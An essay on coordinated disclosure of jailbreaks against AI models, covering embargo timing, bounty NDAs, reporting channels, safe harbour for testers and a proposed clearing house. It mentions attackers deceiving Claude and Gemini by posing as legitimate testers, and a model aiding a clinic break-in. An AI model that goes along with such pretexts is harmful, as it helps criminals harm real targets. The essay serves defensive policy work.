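If the developer fixes the jailbreak after 30 days, the private report does better than three days of public exposure in the first two rows but worse in the third, which is closest to what Linux maintainers describe. If the developer ignores the report for a year, the private report does worse in every row. That risk is the strongest argument for an embargo with a fixed end, since the researcher usually can't know in advance whether the developer will act.

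The table understates the case for secrecy because it counts a day on which one attacker has the method the same as a day on which thousands do. For a jailbreak that helps with mass-casualty weapons, three public days could be far worse than a hundred days in which one person knows the method. The table also understates the case for publication because it assumes that the risk of rediscovery is constant. In Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the first report. For Chrome, that would mean about 6.5% of all flaws were found again within a month, seven times what a constant rate of 10.8% a year would give. Fixes may explain part of this pattern, since people stop finding a flaw once it is gone.

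If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, publishing or fixing one makes little difference to attackers. People have long had the same doubt about publishing and fixing software flaws. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument that once the obvious bugs in a large system are gone, further testing soon brings diminishing returns. The benefit of publishing and fixing a jailbreak probably depends on whether the fix also stops similar attacks.

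### Where a finder could report a jailbreak in August 2026

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both paid for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bug bounties, programmes that reward people for finding flaws. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they find.

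| Channel | Who could report | Confidentiality | How the developer judged severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | By a rubric that participants couldn't see |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | An NDA covered all prompts, answers and findings | By a rubric that participants couldn't see |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | No NDA; publication after agreeing on timing | Anthropic had published a draft scale |
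| Google | Any user, through buttons in the product | None described | None described |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None described | None described |

Meta, Google and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws, which were meant for conventional problems such as a way into another user's account. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google did accept three of the four categories of prompt attack it recognised, but sent reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

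Google said that fixing such content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme was the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this for attackers who copy known jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that Google is right about skilled attackers. Even if a lasting solution takes years, a company can use reports in the meantime. Google's buttons let Barton-Cooper and Gleave flag a bad answer but not describe the method behind it, and nobody acknowledged their report.

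The cyber programme for Fable 5 was much more open. Researchers could report the same jailbreak to other developers, and Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic launched the programme after the government's intervention. They are probably right about the timing, but it still makes sense to be more careful with biology, because fixing a jailbreak doesn't make a dangerous protocol harmless.

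That reason doesn't justify everything in the weapons NDAs. Anthropic's terms also covered jailbreaks it had already fixed, and neither company's terms clearly let a researcher warn other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same method. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the same essay why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some skilled people apparently don't sign them. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet.

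Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason some companies don't answer. If someone later sues the company, a written record that it knew of a danger could help prove negligence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not create one. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence, and SpaceXAI may instead have had too few people reading its email.

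### Limited embargoes and public rubrics

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but limit what they cover. Developers could still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also report the weakness to governments and to any other developer whose model shares it.

Skilled attackers can rebuild a method from some general descriptions, and a developer might object to publishing them for that reason. FAR.AI itself started from published techniques and rewrote them. But skilled attackers are also the most likely to find the method without help, and a general description wouldn't give novices the ready-made prompt they depend on. A developer might also object that some fixes take longer than any fixed embargo allows. An extension could solve this, provided the developer has to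 justify it to someone else.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* shows how much a publisher can reveal without giving attackers a method. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tried known attacks on eight open-weight systems and published the results. On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons withheld the prompts, templates and code, but kept the evidence so that auditors and trusted researchers could examine it. Keeping the attacks secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test.

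Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. MLCommons suggests that these systems may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and that errors in judging the answers could also be responsible. Readers could begin to test these explanations by putting harmless questions in the same form, but only if they have the prompts as well as the published averages.

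Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish the rubrics they use to judge severity, in enough detail for an expert to predict the result, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. The published statistics would show when a developer's leaders overruled that expert. Attackers can learn from a public rubric what a company considers most dangerous, though they could guess most of that. The Frontier Model Forum's scale is now a shared rubric for cyber jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover biology.

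### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith. That promise may not cover people who test for jailbreaks if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), 34 specialists in fields including law and computer security call for stronger protection for independent researchers. In return, the researchers would have to avoid harming real users, protect people's privacy and give the developer a chance to fix a problem before they publish it.

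One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim its protection too. Attackers have already told both Claude and Gemini that they were legitimate testers. But a safe harbour governs how a company treats a tester afterwards, and it doesn't require the model to act on such claims. Conditions on behaviour would also distinguish most criminals from legitimate testers. Someone who breaks into a dental clinic, as bandcampro did, has harmed a real target, whatever they told the model. The harder cases are people who collect dangerous answers for months and report the jailbreak only after the company notices them. A short reporting deadline would help with those.

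For biology, a promise from the developer may not be enough, because the tester ends up holding dangerous information. It would make sense to limit such testing to people whose identity the developer or a third party has checked. This would leave out some good researchers, but they could still report a jailbreak they found by accident.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on many models has to report it many times. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little consistency. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields to fill in ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Some of the systems cover ordinary security flaws, so these counts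 don't show how many organisations let people publish jailbreaks.

Software security has handled this problem since 1988 through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes reports from anyone, contacts every affected company, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory after the fix. No single company can suppress a finding forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body for jailbreaks, which would also grade severity, pay finders from a fund supported by developers, and publish how often models break and how long fixes take. Longpre's group has proposed a related Disclosure Coordination Center, and Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the group was in talks with partners about a pilot.

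Part of the infrastructure for reporting jailbreaks already exists. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, is a free online form that turns one report into a standard file for several recipients. It has six required fields and shows others only when relevant. Developers told the designers that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the person accessed it. Most existing forms don't specifically ask for these details, and screenshots on social media often lack them.

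*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when the tool came out on 1 July 2026. For other organisations, the finder could download the report as a file and send it. One of the tool's connections is to CERT/CC, whose specialists will review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

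A clearing house would hold working attacks on many companies' models, which would make it a much better target for thieves than any one researcher's laptop. It could reduce the danger by storing methods without the harmful answers and by deleting prompts after a fix, and developers already keep similar files. If a dozen companies receive a jailbreak, more people could also leak it, and a company could test the method on a rival's model. An embargo therefore has to be shorter when more companies know about the jailbreak.

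A flood of reports could also overwhelm the clearing house, as has happened to Linux maintainers. A jailbreak report is easier to test automatically than many bug reports, because the clearing house can run the prompt and see whether the model complies. But judging whether the answer is dangerous takes an expert, and there are few experts in chemical or biological weapons. Duplicate reports would have some value, because the clearing house could record when separate people reported the same method and measure how often people independently rediscover a jailbreak. The example above used an invented number for this.

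Developers do not have to take part. A company that ignores emails could also ignore a clearing house, unless the clearing house was willing to publish when the embargo ended. The clearing house might hesitate to publish if that company helped pay for its bounties.

### What secrecy takes out of the record

Confidentiality terms affect which jailbreaks the public hears about. Suppose, hypothetically, that five people independently find a universal jailbreak of a model and each has an 80% chance of being under an NDA. Even if everyone without an NDA publishes, there is a 33% chance that all five are under one and the public hears nothing. A bounty that requires an NDA and attracts more of the best testers makes this silence more likely, although it may also make the model safer.

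When a developer requires NDAs, a lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards are strong. Public reports come disproportionately from people who refused the terms, never applied, or work for organisations with their own agreements, such as the AI Security Institute. Their findings may differ a lot from those submitted to the bounty programme, and nobody outside the developer can tell by how much.

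Keeping a jailbreak secret also hides how long the developer took to fix it. If the finder of a biology jailbreak can't mention it, the developer gets no public credit for repairing it in two days and no blame for taking six months. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards, which allows some outside scrutiny. But this doesn't help researchers or voters unless officials publish what they learn.

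Developers could publish most of this information without releasing any jailbreak prompts. Each developer could state how many people tested a model and for how long, how many universal jailbreaks they reported in each domain, how long each one took to find and fix, and how many still worked on a retest. A developer that tests more would report more jailbreaks, so readers would need to see the testing hours alongside the count. An auditor with access to the reports would also need to check the figures, because a developer that grades its own jailbreaks could lower the count by classifying fewer of them as universal.
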